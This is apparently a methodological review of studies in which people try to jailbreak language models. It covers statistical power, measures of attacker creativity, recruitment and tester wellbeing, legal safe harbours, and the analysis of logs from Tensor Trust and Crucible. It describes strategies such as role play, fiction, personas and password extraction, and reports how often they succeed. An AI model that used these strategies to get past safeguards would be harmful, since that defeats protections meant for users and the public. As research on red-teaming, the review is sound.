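A difference of 0.6 is substantial. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI help would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about two times in three. The experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect that large, but a poor chance of detecting a much smaller one.

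The t value implies an observed difference of 0.30 standard deviations (1.44 × √(2/46)). If the researchers subtracted the AI group's average from the other group's, the minus sign means that the people with AI help did better. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes a slight disadvantage, no effect and a fairly large benefit. If the true benefit were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about seven times in ten at the usual significance threshold. Detecting it reliably would take about 175 people per group.

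The study had even less statistical power to show whether AI helps experts more than novices. Within each group, it compared 23 people who had AI with 23 who did not, so it could reliably detect only an effect of more than 0.8 standard deviations. To reliably detect a difference between the benefit for experts and the benefit for novices, that difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations.

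The reported p value of 0.1159 is also inconsistent with the t value. For 92 people in two groups, t = −1.4373 gives a two-sided p of about 0.154, and no version of the two-sided test can bring it below 0.150. A p of 0.1159 would need a t of about ±1.59. A one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, would give about 0.077, which is significant at the paper's threshold of 0.1. One of the printed numbers is probably an error. The difference is not significant at that threshold with either two-sided value, but the inconsistency is a reason to prefer the confidence interval to the significance result.

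Yu and colleagues warn against reading their result as proof that AI is useless, and explain it by noting that people did well without AI. This may be right, and it suggests a further problem with the task. When they tested existing jailbreak prompts with six kinds of forbidden request in the same paper, misinformation was among the kinds most likely to get a detailed answer, so a fake news story was fairly easy to obtain. When many people can reach the top score of 3 unaided, an assistant has little room to improve their results, even if it might be useful on a harder task or against a better-protected model.

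### Measuring inventiveness as well as success

Psychologists who study creativity usually ask people for many solutions to a problem and score them in several ways. This scoring also works well for attackers, because an attacker's best score can't show whether they invented an approach or copied one.

The number of ideas is how many different techniques a person tries. The number of strategies is how many general approaches those techniques belong to. Rarity is how unusual a strategy is among the people in the study, and effectiveness is whether it worked. Psychologists call the first three measures fluency, flexibility and originality.

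Suppose 50 people each send ten messages to the bakery's assistant. Forty-five ask for the cake's name outright, 30 use fiction, 20 pose as a supplier, five ask for a riddle, and one, Mira, asks which allergens next month's cake contains. We can measure a strategy's rarity as 1 minus the share of people who used it, so fiction scores 1 − 30/50 = 0.4 and the allergen question scores 0.98.

Tom asks directly for the name once, then writes nine stories with different settings, two of which get him the name. Mira tries all five strategies, using one technique for each, and repeats some of her messages. Her riddle and her allergen question each work once.

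| Measure | Tom | Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Ideas | 10 | 5 |
| Strategies | 2 | 5 |
| Average rarity of strategies tried | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Average rarity of strategies that worked | 0.40 | 0.94 |

Tom and Mira have identical attack success rates. Tom had twice as many ideas, but Mira's were more varied, and few others thought of the ones that worked for her. The last row comes closest to the standard definition of creativity, since it counts only ideas that are both unusual and effective. A defender could learn from Tom's record that a safeguard which stops most stories will still let some through, and from Mira's about two gaps that may have been unknown.

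These scores depend on choices the researcher should make before seeing the results. If the codebook treats a riddle as a kind of fiction, Mira's strategy count drops by one. Coders also have to agree on the categories, which they can check with Cohen's kappa. Rarity depends on who else is in the study. People who send more messages have more chances to be original, so it helps to compare everyone over the same number of attempts.

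Counting different words can overstate the variety of an attacker's strategies. *PersonaTeaming* calculated diversity in its automated tests from the word overlap between prompts, giving higher scores for less overlap. Tom's nine stories might score well on such a measure if he set them at a wedding, in a prison and on a submarine, although he used only one strategy apart from asking outright.

The same tests illustrate why success and variety need separate scores. A language model wrote the attacks, with or without a persona, a short description of a character whose point of view the attack should reflect. With no persona, 15.3 per cent of attacks succeeded on average and the diversity score was 0.592. One fixed persona, a person who recasts requests in earlier historical periods, raised success to 25.7 per cent but lowered diversity slightly, to 0.580. Personas of everyday users, newly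 generated for each prompt, barely changed the success rate, at 16.0 per cent, but produced the highest diversity, 0.670, an advantage that a success score alone would have missed.

Effectiveness also needs a clear definition. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes an online game much like the password game, in which players try to extract a password from a protected model. A program can check whether the player has the password, so nobody has to judge how harmful a reply is. The paper proposes two session-level measures. The attacker failure rate is the share of sessions in which the attacker never succeeds, and attacks per exploit measures how many messages a successful attacker needs. If every session had one message, the attacker failure rate would be 1 minus the attack success rate, but the two differ when sessions are longer. The game's weakness is that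 players either get the password or don't, whereas an answer to a harmful request can be vague, partly useful or wrong.

### Studies with people since 2025

As of December 2026, no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to different training, instructions or pay and then had them jailbreak a model. Several studies come close enough to show what random assignment would have added.

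In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in South Korea try to draw prejudiced statements out of chatbots. All of them had attended universities outside Seoul and had experienced the stigma attached to them. After a 20-minute introduction, they worked for 45 minutes and could consult a card of six optional strategies. They recorded 82 attacks and judged 52 successful. Each attack was a conversation averaging 6.7 exchanges, much longer than an attempt in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, so the two studies' success rates are not comparable.

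Participants relied heavily on the card. Most kept it open in another window, and one described returning to it again and again before getting "the hang of it". One participant ignored it and looked up jailbreaking techniques in academic papers. Everyone received the card, so there is no way to tell how they would have done without it. It may have made them more successful, narrowed their thinking or both. Giving the card to a random ten of the 20 would have allowed a comparison, though with groups that small only a very large effect would have been detectable.

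The researchers report that people improved markedly after their first success. That fits learning, but part of the improvement comes from splitting the attacks at that point. Every attack before a person's first success is a failure, so even someone whose chance of success never changed would appear to improve afterward. A fairer test would compare, for example, everyone's first two attacks with their next two.

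Role play worked in 26 of 37 attacks, while asking the model to report on society as it is worked in 7 of 16. These success rates also need careful interpretation, because participants chose their own strategies and may have saved some for later, when they had more practice, or for chatbots that seemed easier. The experimenter would have to assign the strategies to find out which works best.

The study includes a real example of the difference between Tom and Mira. One participant made eight attacks, and five of them used role play with a different character each time, so she had many ideas but one main strategy. Kim and colleagues call this pattern reuse and found it in other participants too. Fourteen of the 20 participants said that 45 minutes was too short, so a longer session might have produced more varied strategies, or only more characters for the same one.

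In *PersonaTeaming*, the 11 professionals spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, then ten minutes with a tool that suggested types of risk and styles of attack, and then 30 minutes with a tool that rewrote prompts to suit personas of their own. Because everyone followed this order, a better result in the last session could come from the tool, from practice or from having three times as long. Researchers usually address this by randomizing the order and keeping the sessions equally long.

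Their comments nevertheless suggest that writing in the first person may make people more reluctant to push for harmful content, a hypothesis worth testing. Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona about themselves. People who wrote as "I" held back more than people who wrote about a character, and one participant recalled, "I kept pulling back." But bolder people may simply prefer inventing characters. To separate these explanations, a researcher could assign half the participants to write in the first person and half in the third, then compare how far they went.

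Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *EvalAssist*, ran a controlled experiment with fifteen data scientists and engineers, who were not attacking a model but writing and revising the criteria that an AI judge uses to assess text. Each participant used both a method that scores one text at a time and a method that picks the better of two, and they ran more evaluations with the first. Having each person try both conditions is efficient because it removes differences between people from the comparison. The design suits experiments on jailbreaking less well, because someone who discovers in the first condition that riddles work will still know it in the second.

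The experiment is more directly relevant to how to score attacks. Ashktorab and colleagues build on earlier research that found "criteria drift", in which people change their standards as they see more output. If a judge reads a hundred replies from attackers who had AI help and then a hundred from attackers who didn't, the judge may score the second group more strictly or more leniently. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the criteria in advance, shuffling the replies and hiding which group each came from.

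### Instructions as an experimental factor

The wording of instructions given to people attacking a model may influence what they find. To study this, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated. The instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Some merely told people to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm and defined each one. Their length ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

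They then ran an experiment with language models in place of people. They started from five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red teamers, including the set used by Kim and colleagues. A language model rewrote each set to focus on harm to people's autonomy, bodies or minds, at three levels of detail: the general kind of harm, a narrower subtype, or the subtype plus one example. With one version for each combination of harm and detail, this produced 45 instruction sets.

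The same model then followed each set to write 100 attack prompts, which an automated method refined. Sending these to five target models made 22,500 simulated attacks (45 sets × 100 prompts × 5 models), of which 20,812 produced usable data. Another model scored each reply out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Assigned or measured | Share of attacks that succeeded |
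|---|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Assigned | General 18.3%, narrower 16.1%, most specific 17.3% |
| Length | Measured | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | Measured | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | Measured | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four features were statistically significant, but the evidence behind them differs a great deal. The researchers assigned the level of detail, so the instructions caused the difference in success between levels on these models. The effect is small and varies by kind of harm. Success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific for harm to autonomy and physical harm, but for psychological harm it recovered at the most specific level, from 16.0 to 22.7 per cent. The averages therefore don't justify making instructions either vague or very precise for all three kinds of harm.

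Examples and definitions, on the other hand, came with the original instructions, so either all nine versions of an original had them or none did. The comparison is therefore between a few of the five originals and the rest, and the thousands of attacks add less information than they seem to. If the originals with examples were also clearer or more forceful, the analysis could wrongly attribute their success to the examples. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their statistical model partly adjusts for differences between originals, but five originals are very few for estimating those differences. The ranking by length also changes with adjustment. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did best after the model adjusted for the other features.

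The researchers compared the effect of the instructions with the effect of the choice of target. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. The main patterns also held when a stronger commercial model wrote the attacks, and when one was the target. So, at least when the attacker is automated, an organisation that reports a success rate without the instructions omits something nearly as important as the name of the target model.

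Researchers still need to test whether the same is true of people. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research with human participants. Some of their explanations apply only to models. For example, they suggest that definitions of harm may lower success by triggering safety refusals, but people don't have safety training that makes them refuse the task. People also skim long instructions, get bored, ask the organiser what a sentence means and bring in outside ideas.

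Research on human creativity gives some reason to expect an effect. Feffer and colleagues cite a 1957 study by Christensen, Guilford and Wilson, which found that telling people to be creative could make their ideas more creative. Later studies found that the effect varies with the task and with what else the instructions contain. Examples could raise attackers' success rate, as they seemed to do for models, but also make their approaches more alike, as famous prompts may have done for the experts on GPT-3.5. The simulation's main results are all success rates, so they could not show whether approaches became more alike.

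A human experiment on examples would be feasible but large. Assume that examples would raise people's success rate from 14.4 to 21.7 per cent of attempts, as in the simulation. The number of independent attempts needed in each group, for 80 per cent power, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives about 430. But attempts by one person are not independent, because a skilled attacker succeeds repeatedly and a poor one fails repeatedly. If each person makes ten attempts, and the correlation between attempts by the same person is 0.2 (a guess that a pilot study should check), the researcher has to multiply by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. That makes about 1,200 attempts, or 120 people in each group.

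By the same calculation, a study of the difference between general and narrower descriptions of harm (18.3 against 16.1 per cent) would need nearly 1,300 people in each group. A public game with thousands of players could recruit that many, but a laboratory probably could not.

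## Who takes part, and the limits ethics sets

A public game could supply thousands of attackers, but they would all be people who enjoy that sort of game. Recruiting more of them would make estimates more precise but wouldn't make the sample more typical. To judge how typical the players are, researchers need to know something about everyone who tries to get past a safeguard, including those who never post about it or volunteer for a study.

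### How many people try

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) provides an estimate for the UK. In June and July 2024, the researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, to screen 3,270 adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 (35.7 per cent) used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. The researchers invited these weekly users to a five-minute survey and kept 906 responses after removing people who had rushed, failed a quality check or turned out not to use chatbots.

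Grosse and Ebert avoided the word "jailbreak" in their questions, since people may do it without calling it that. They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. They then asked those who said yes whether they had ever tried to make it produce something "it intentionally refused to at first". In all, 114 people had tried once and 117 more than once.

The paper reports these 231 people as 28 per cent, their share of the 834 people whose answers about refusals it gives. They make up about 25 per cent of the full 906. Of the 351 people who remembered a refusal, 66 per cent had at some point tried to change the chatbot's answer. If the weekly users who didn't complete the survey behaved like those who did, nearly one UK adult in ten had tried it, not counting anyone who used chatbots less than weekly.

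About 32 per cent of the men had tried jailbreaking, compared with 16 per cent of the women. Part of this gap may come from the first question, because women may have run into fewer refusals. The paper doesn't break refusals down by gender. The newest and longest-standing chatbot users were more likely to have tried than those in between. The share also rose with people's confidence in using chatbots, but did not differ significantly by age. When Grosse and Ebert put such traits into a single regression, none of them significantly predicted jailbreaking, which is hard to reconcile with a twofold difference between men and women.

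The 28 per cent may be too high as a measure of jailbreaking. It counts everyone who tried, because the survey had no question about success. It also includes people who were clearing up a misunderstanding, such as one who insisted, "I was doing nothing wrong". Another was writing a book with a gory scene. And 47 people said they noticed a refusal because the chatbot gave an error, which may have been a technical fault.

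The figure may also be too low. An experienced attacker who opens with a story and gets what she wants at once never meets a refusal, so she would not have reached the second question. Others may have forgotten, or preferred not to say even in an anonymous survey. Three volunteers who tested the questionnaire while thinking aloud all found the jailbreak questions unclear, and the researchers rewrote them. But the answer options still jumped from "once" to "frequently", leaving no obvious choice for someone who had tried three times.

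Grosse and Ebert relied on people's own accounts because reading their chats would have invaded their privacy and a test session would have been unnatural. Despite its faults, the survey is a useful check on studies of enthusiasts. Of the 231 people who had tried to get past a chatbot's safeguards, 129 wanted to explore what it could do, 121 did it for fun and 120 wanted specific information. Many gave more than one reason. Interviews with hobbyists are likely to miss people who just want an answer and forget the episode once they have it.

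### Whom researchers reach

Suppose 1,000 people try to get the bakery's assistant to reveal the name of next month's cake. 900 give up within three messages, and 100 keep trying all afternoon. Half of the persistent people post about it on a forum, but only 1 per cent of the others do. A researcher who recruits everyone who posted will find 50 persistent people and 9 casual ones. She will conclude that 85 per cent of attackers are persistent, when the true figure is 10 per cent. Recruiting from a larger forum of the same kind would make her more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

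The 28 people in the study by Inie and colleagues came from such a circle, and few were women. In the UK survey, women made up 26 per cent of those who had tried to defeat a model's safeguards. The shortage of women among enthusiasts may therefore partly reflect who attacks models, but a study with hardly any women still leaves out a sizeable group.

Students are easier to recruit than enthusiasts. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise with 48 master's students from a seminar course on AI and robotics at Sapienza University of Rome. Each had a two-hour session with Minerva, a small Italian and English model. The students worked mostly in Italian and produced 1,364 conversations, averaging 2.95 attacking messages each. That is about 84 messages per student, or one every minute and a half, including time spent reading replies. The exercise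 collected many quick attacks by technically trained young people, but they may have had little of a hobbyist's persistence, since the organisers chose the target and the tasks.

Companies have used crowdworkers when they needed many attackers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes an early project in which Anthropic hired several hundred people without special training and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The same workers judged whether the replies were harmful. This shows what beginners can do under instruction, but people who judge their own attacks may overrate how well they worked.

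Professionals know more about the systems, but their employers often restrict what they can say. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be unable to turn down a red-teaming assignment, and that non-disclosure agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. Companies also use outside experts. OpenAI consulted more than 50 before it released GPT-4 in 2023, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the departments that deal with abuse on online platforms. Companies sometimes reward such experts with prestige, free use of a model or job opportunities instead of money, which favours people who can afford to work without pay.

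Criminals avoid researchers, so attackers look more playful and more willing to share ideas in studies than they really are. They may also look more inventive, because someone who only wants the output can copy the first method that works and stop, while an enthusiast may keep looking for a more interesting one. This is a guess, and testing it requires the records that criminals leave behind.

Secretive experts are missing from these studies for other reasons. A technique may stop working soon after its inventor publishes it, so she has reason to keep it to herself. Another expert may have signed a contract that forbids her to discuss her techniques. Studies that lack these experts underestimate the best attackers and so overestimate the safeguards.

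Researchers also mostly study languages they can read. Giarrusso and colleagues knew of no earlier collection of Italian conversations, rather than single messages, labelled by type of jailbreak, even though Italian has tens of millions of speakers. If developers have tested a model less thoroughly in some languages, studies in English will overestimate how well its safeguards work. They will also miss approaches that depend on a dialect, a pun or a local form of politeness.

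### What the work does to testers

Anyone who recruits people to attack a model has to consider what the model may show them. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *AURA*, a study of people who moderate online content, label data or red-team AI systems. In mid-2023 they surveyed 67 people, including nine red teamers, and interviewed 22, including seven red teamers.

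Some red teamers described moral injury, the distress that comes from acting against one's own values. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors talk. The researchers found that the better people were at getting harmful output from a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. Red teaming differs from moderating posts because the tester helps create the material.

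The survey's averages are less alarming. Participants rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5, between fair and good, and reported that nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. People who worked with the material for more hours a day without a break slept worse. The correlation was 0.43, so those hours account for about 18 per cent of the differences in sleep. However, most respondents were moderators, and 61 per cent of all respondents handled content for 30 to 40 hours a week, while the red teamers' median was 15 hours. Nine people are far too few to show how common distress is among red teamers.

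Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that employers should treat red teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. They base their argument on comparisons with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, and collected no new data from testers. Citing Zhang and colleagues and press accounts, they write that red teamers report nightmares and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. That may be true of individuals, but it sounds more general than the survey supports.

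Their comparison with virtual reality is stronger. They cite an experiment by Slater and colleagues in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was milder when they communicated with her only through text, but still above normal. People who attack a chatbot may therefore feel stress even if they know it can't be hurt.

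Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's crowdworkers felt positively about their work. The two findings can both be right, since tasks differ and people who hate the work tend to leave before anyone surveys them. At the 2023 DEF CON event, which drew more than 2,000 volunteers, organisers pointed out that nobody had used the therapists on call. Gillespie and colleagues warn against taking this as reassurance, since people may avoid a therapist because of stigma or because they don't realise they need one. All of Zhang and colleagues' respondents had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it.

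Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing "de-roling" from actors, who use set routines to leave a character behind after a performance. They also recommend varied assignments and regular conversations with other testers. They cite a study of moderators in which talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, while using mental health services made no significant difference. These measures have had little testing among red teamers, so a researcher who adopts them should also record whether they help.

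### What protecting participants costs a study

Organisers can warn people about the content, encourage breaks and let them skip topics. These precautions are sensible, but they change who does each task. If everyone who finds racist text unbearable skips that task, those who remain are less easily upset, and the researcher can no longer fairly compare their success rate with that of the group on another task. Recording who opted out, and when, at least shows the size of the problem.

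Another precaution is to give participants a prepared list of prompts, which spares them the unpleasant job of inventing attacks. One red teamer in *AURA* liked working from such a list because of the reassurance that "I didn't come up with this". A study of how people invent attacks can't use this precaution, because it would remove what the researcher wants to study.

Ethics committees, which review most university research involving people, also expect participants to give informed consent and to be free to refuse. Researchers have to take extra care to ensure that freedom when the participants are a professor's own students or a company's employees. Protecting confidentiality can also limit what a study finds. Zhang and colleagues did not ask respondents where they worked, to keep them from being identified, and so could not compare one employer with another.

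### Whether a harmless task is a good substitute

The easiest way to protect people is to give them something harmless to extract, such as a password or the name of a cake. The researcher can then publish every message, but can't easily tell whether people would act the same way if they were after something harmful.

The Rome exercise used both kinds of task. Some students tried to discover a hidden word or get around an arbitrary rule, while others tried to draw out biased statements or information that could cause physical harm. Giarrusso and colleagues assigned each group to one area, so any difference in results between the tasks could also come from differences between the students. A direct test would have the same people attempt both kinds of task in random order, but none of the studies discussed so far has done this.

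Some behaviour probably carries over. People can reword a refused request, or keep the part of a story that the model accepted, whatever they are after. The techniques that work may differ, though. The castle keeper could give away a hidden word in a riddle because the word is short, but nobody can get a long and accurate set of instructions that way. The safeguard differs too. The organisers told Minerva to keep its word secret by adding a rule to its standing instructions, whereas models usually decline dangerous requests because of their training.

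People's feelings may matter even more. Someone asking for a cake's name has no reason to hesitate, but professionals in *PersonaTeaming* held back when they had to write harmful requests in their own voice. A harmless task also causes little of the stress that Slater's participants felt, and Pendse and colleagues cite research in which lasting, uncontrollable stress made people less creative. If these feelings affect how people attack a model, attackers will seem bolder and more inventive on a harmless task than they would be on a harmful one. A criminal who is used to harmful material might not show this difference.

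As a closer substitute, researchers could train a small model to refuse a harmless subject, such as how to make meringue, and ask people to get a complete recipe from it. The refusals would come from training, and success would require a long answer that someone could check for accuracy. The task would still lack the discomfort and the risk, so researchers would learn more about technique than about who is willing to try.

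### Publishing what participants find

A study with real targets may find a jailbreak that works on a widely used product. People who find software flaws usually tell the manufacturer privately and allow time for a repair before publishing. Researchers can do the same with jailbreaks if they decide before the first session who will report a finding, and tell participants so in the consent form. After one company repairs its model, an attacker can still try the same message on another company's model.

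Researchers who withhold the messages make their work harder for others to check. A reader who sees only that 40 attempts were coded as "fiction" can't tell whether she would have coded them the same way. Giarrusso and colleagues published their whole collection with its labels. Anthropic released transcripts from its crowdworkers but, according to Giarrusso and colleagues, not its labels for the techniques. One compromise is to publish the codebook and each session's sequence of codes, and to share the messages only with researchers who agree to keep them private.

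### Account bans and the law

Attacking a commercial chatbot, even for research, often breaks its terms of service. Companies have suspended researchers' accounts, and some researchers fear legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the problem, reports that people without connections to leading laboratories are the most worried about their accounts and their chances of a job at those companies later. The companies give explicit permission only to some researchers, whom they choose themselves. Fear of punishment and selective permission therefore push studies further towards people the companies already know.

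*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against people who do research in good faith and in the public interest, provided they follow established rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to close their accounts. Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. They objected in particular that Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide for themselves what counted as good faith. Policies have changed since then; one example is Anthropic's 2026 programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5.

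A company's promise can't change the law. In the United States, people who look for flaws in ordinary software have some legal protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the US Copyright Office recognised a gap in protection for AI research but didn't grant an exemption. Some kinds of testing may still fall under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted material, or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

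The case for protection is that outsiders find things that employees overlook or can't discuss, and that the public otherwise has to trust a company's tests of its own product. Stanford HAI attributes developers' reluctance to a fear of exposing flaws. Developers also have a better reason to be careful, because anyone can claim to be a researcher. Grosse and Ebert observe that a company may find it hard to tell playful behaviour from a real attack. The proposal partly addresses this by protecting only those who report what they find. But a company has to decide whether to close an account during the attack, before it knows whether a report will follow.

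Researchers could register their studies in advance with a university or another independent body, though this would again favour people with connections. They can also avoid the problem by running their own chatbot, but it would be a less realistic target. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the security firm HackerOne launched shared rules under which organisations can authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. The rules can protect testers only from organisations that adopt them, so a hobbyist still has to find out whether the organisation behind a chatbot has done so before attacking it.

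## What message logs show and what they leave out

A message log records what people typed to a model, what it replied and when. It can include people who would never agree to an interview, think-aloud session, diary study or experiment, such as a beginner who gave up after two tries or a criminal who didn't expect anyone to read the messages. It also records failed attempts that people forget. Errors can occur at every step of turning a log into findings, which requires collecting the messages, dividing them into sessions, labeling the strategies, judging which attempts succeeded and working out which ones came from the same person.

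### Collecting messages and cutting them into sessions

Researchers get logs from the company that runs a model, from games and competitions, from screenshots that users post, or from an attacker's own computer. A company has the messages its users sent to its own model, but not those they sent to a competitor's. Users post only the screenshots they think are worth showing.

The prizes that competition organisers offer affect what their logs contain. In the contest behind *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and competitors could take the prize from each other by finding a shorter prompt. The log of such a contest probably contains many attempts to shorten a prompt that already worked, which other attackers would have little reason to make.

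Cleaning the data can remove evidence too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deleted repeats of the same attack on the same model and task from its competition data. This stops copies from inflating the totals, but researchers studying how people iterate need to know when they repeat themselves. In the password game, the player sent her first message twice because models sometimes respond differently to the same message, and this cleaning would have erased the second attempt.

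Next, researchers decide how long a pause must be to end a session. Suppose a visitor sends the bakery's assistant messages at 12:00, 12:02, 12:09, 12:11 and 12:50. She had three sessions if any pause of more than five minutes ends a session, and two if the limit is 30 minutes.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) used a five-minute limit on pauses within a session to study Crucible, a website where people practise attacking models. A visitor might read a refusal, think for seven minutes and return with a better idea. Researchers would want to study that pause, but the limit treats it as a gap between two sessions. A much longer limit could join a lunchtime attack to an unrelated one in the afternoon. It helps to repeat the analysis with several limits and report whether the results change.

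Mulla and colleagues also excluded sessions shorter than a second as probable technical faults. Taken literally, this rule removes everyone who sent one message and left, since a session with one message has no duration.

### Labelling strategies

Few teams can label hundreds of thousands of messages by hand, so they use software to group them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied Tensor Trust, a 2023 online game in which players write instructions to guard a virtual bank account and try to break into each other's. They split each attack into overlapping runs of five characters and compared the runs:

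similarity = runs found in both attacks / runs found in either attack.

Chen and colleagues put an attack in an existing family if its similarity to the family's first member was at least 0.6. For example, if two attacks contain 100 different runs each and have 75 in common, they contain 125 different runs between them, so their similarity is 75/125 = 0.6. The rule sorted 271,378 different texts into 121,226 families.

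A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study then read 130 pairs of attacks from the same families and judged that both attacks used the same technique in 98 per cent of the pairs. The assistant also read 30 pairs that were in different families but would have shared one at a threshold of 0.5. All 30 looked like edited copies, so the stricter threshold had separated some texts that belonged together. The number of families ranges from about 99,000 at a threshold of 0.5 to about 164,000 at 0.8, so a count means little unless the threshold is stated. Even with a good threshold, the method groups attacks by wording and not by strategy, so Tom's nine stories about the bakery would probably end up in nine families.

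Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to describe up to eight strategies in each submission. Software sorted the resulting descriptions, about 150,000 in total, into nearly 1,000 groups. Another model and the researchers then reduced these to 27 strategies.

Attempts were labelled with four strategies on average, and a successful attempt counted as a success for every strategy on its label list, including any that had made no difference. The three most successful strategies had success rates of 4.3, 4.1 and 4.0 per cent, not far above the 3.2 per cent for all attempts. The researchers also warn that a person who kept using one strategy could skew its rate.

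All these labels describe the text, which may not match what the attacker was doing. In the password game, the coder who had only the log mistook a test message for a change of strategy.

### Judging success and linking attempts

In some tasks, a program can check whether an attack worked. An attack in Tensor Trust succeeds only if the model's entire reply is "access granted". If the model adds an offer of help, the attack fails, although a research assistant thought that 69 per cent of such near misses read as granting access. Players went by the score when choosing which attacks to reuse. They took 10 per cent of the attacks that had beaten them and used them against somebody else within a week, but did so with only 1 per cent of the near misses.

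Identifying harmful answers usually takes a human or automated judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested automated judges on 400 replies that three people had labelled as failed, partial or successful jailbreaks. Agreement among the three was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works with more than two coders and can treat "failed" and "partial" as closer together than "failed" and "successful". This is good agreement, but the sample included outright refusals, which are easy to label. The study also used a second dataset that excluded refusals to focus on unclear cases, but it gives no agreement figure for that dataset.

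A success may also be partly luck. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, some of the attacks failed.

Most logs identify accounts rather than people. A team may share one account, and one person may have several. If someone changes accounts halfway through a long series of attempts, the log appears to show one person who gave up and a beginner who succeeded quickly.

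Chen and colleagues estimated that players used an attack that had beaten them 8.8 percentage points more often than a comparable one they had never received. In 637 cases, a player used an attack within ten minutes of receiving it. Some of these may have been one person operating both accounts, which would look like one player learning from another. When the researchers left out all 637 cases, the estimate fell to 7.5 percentage points, so possible double accounts explain little of the result.

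### One log, four success rates

Crucible's log contains 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 language-model challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In many challenges, the user tries to extract a hidden string called a flag. The site checks answers automatically, so there is little dispute over which attempts succeeded, but the success rate still depends heavily on what one counts.

| Unit counted | Successes | Total | Success rate |
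|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 4,214 | 214,271 | 1.97% |
| User-challenge pairs | 3,233 | 6,627 | 48.8% |
| Users who solved at least one challenge | about 986 | 1,674 | 58.9% |
| Challenges that somebody solved | 30 | 30 | 100% |

A user-challenge pair is all of one person's work on one challenge, however many messages it took. The totals for pairs are sums of the results that Mulla and colleagues give for each challenge. Successful attempts outnumbered solved pairs because some people solved the same challenge more than once.

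A company could cite the first row to argue that safeguards stop 98 per cent of attacks, and a critic could cite the last row to argue that every safeguard fails. Pairs are the most useful unit for a defender who wants to know how likely a visitor is to get through eventually.

The success rate per attempt also depends on a few extreme cases. A challenge called brig1 drew 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and only 0.03 per cent of them succeeded. Without it, the overall success rate would be about 2.6 per cent. One user made 37,698 attempts, or 17.6 per cent of the total. The median user made 18 and the average was 128. Researchers who describe the typical attempt in this log will therefore mostly be describing a small number of very active people.

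Mulla and colleagues conclude that persistence often led to success, yet users spent a median of 22 minutes on challenges they solved and 42 minutes on those they did not. Persistence may still help. People usually stop once they succeed, which keeps successful efforts short, and hard challenges tend to produce long efforts that fail. Because users chose their own challenges and when to stop, the log can't easily separate these effects from the effect of persistence.

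### Automated and manual attempts on Crucible

Crucible's users could type into a chat window or have a program send messages for them. Mulla and colleagues inferred which method people had used from their behaviour. At first, they classed a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They also labelled 159 sessions by hand. They trained a statistical classifier on features such as the number and regularity of messages, and two language models then read the sessions it flagged as probably automated.

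The researchers classed 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated. They write that a flag from either language model was enough, but one model alone had flagged 881 sessions, so the published numbers are slightly inconsistent. They also acknowledge that the method probably mistook some methodical people for programs.

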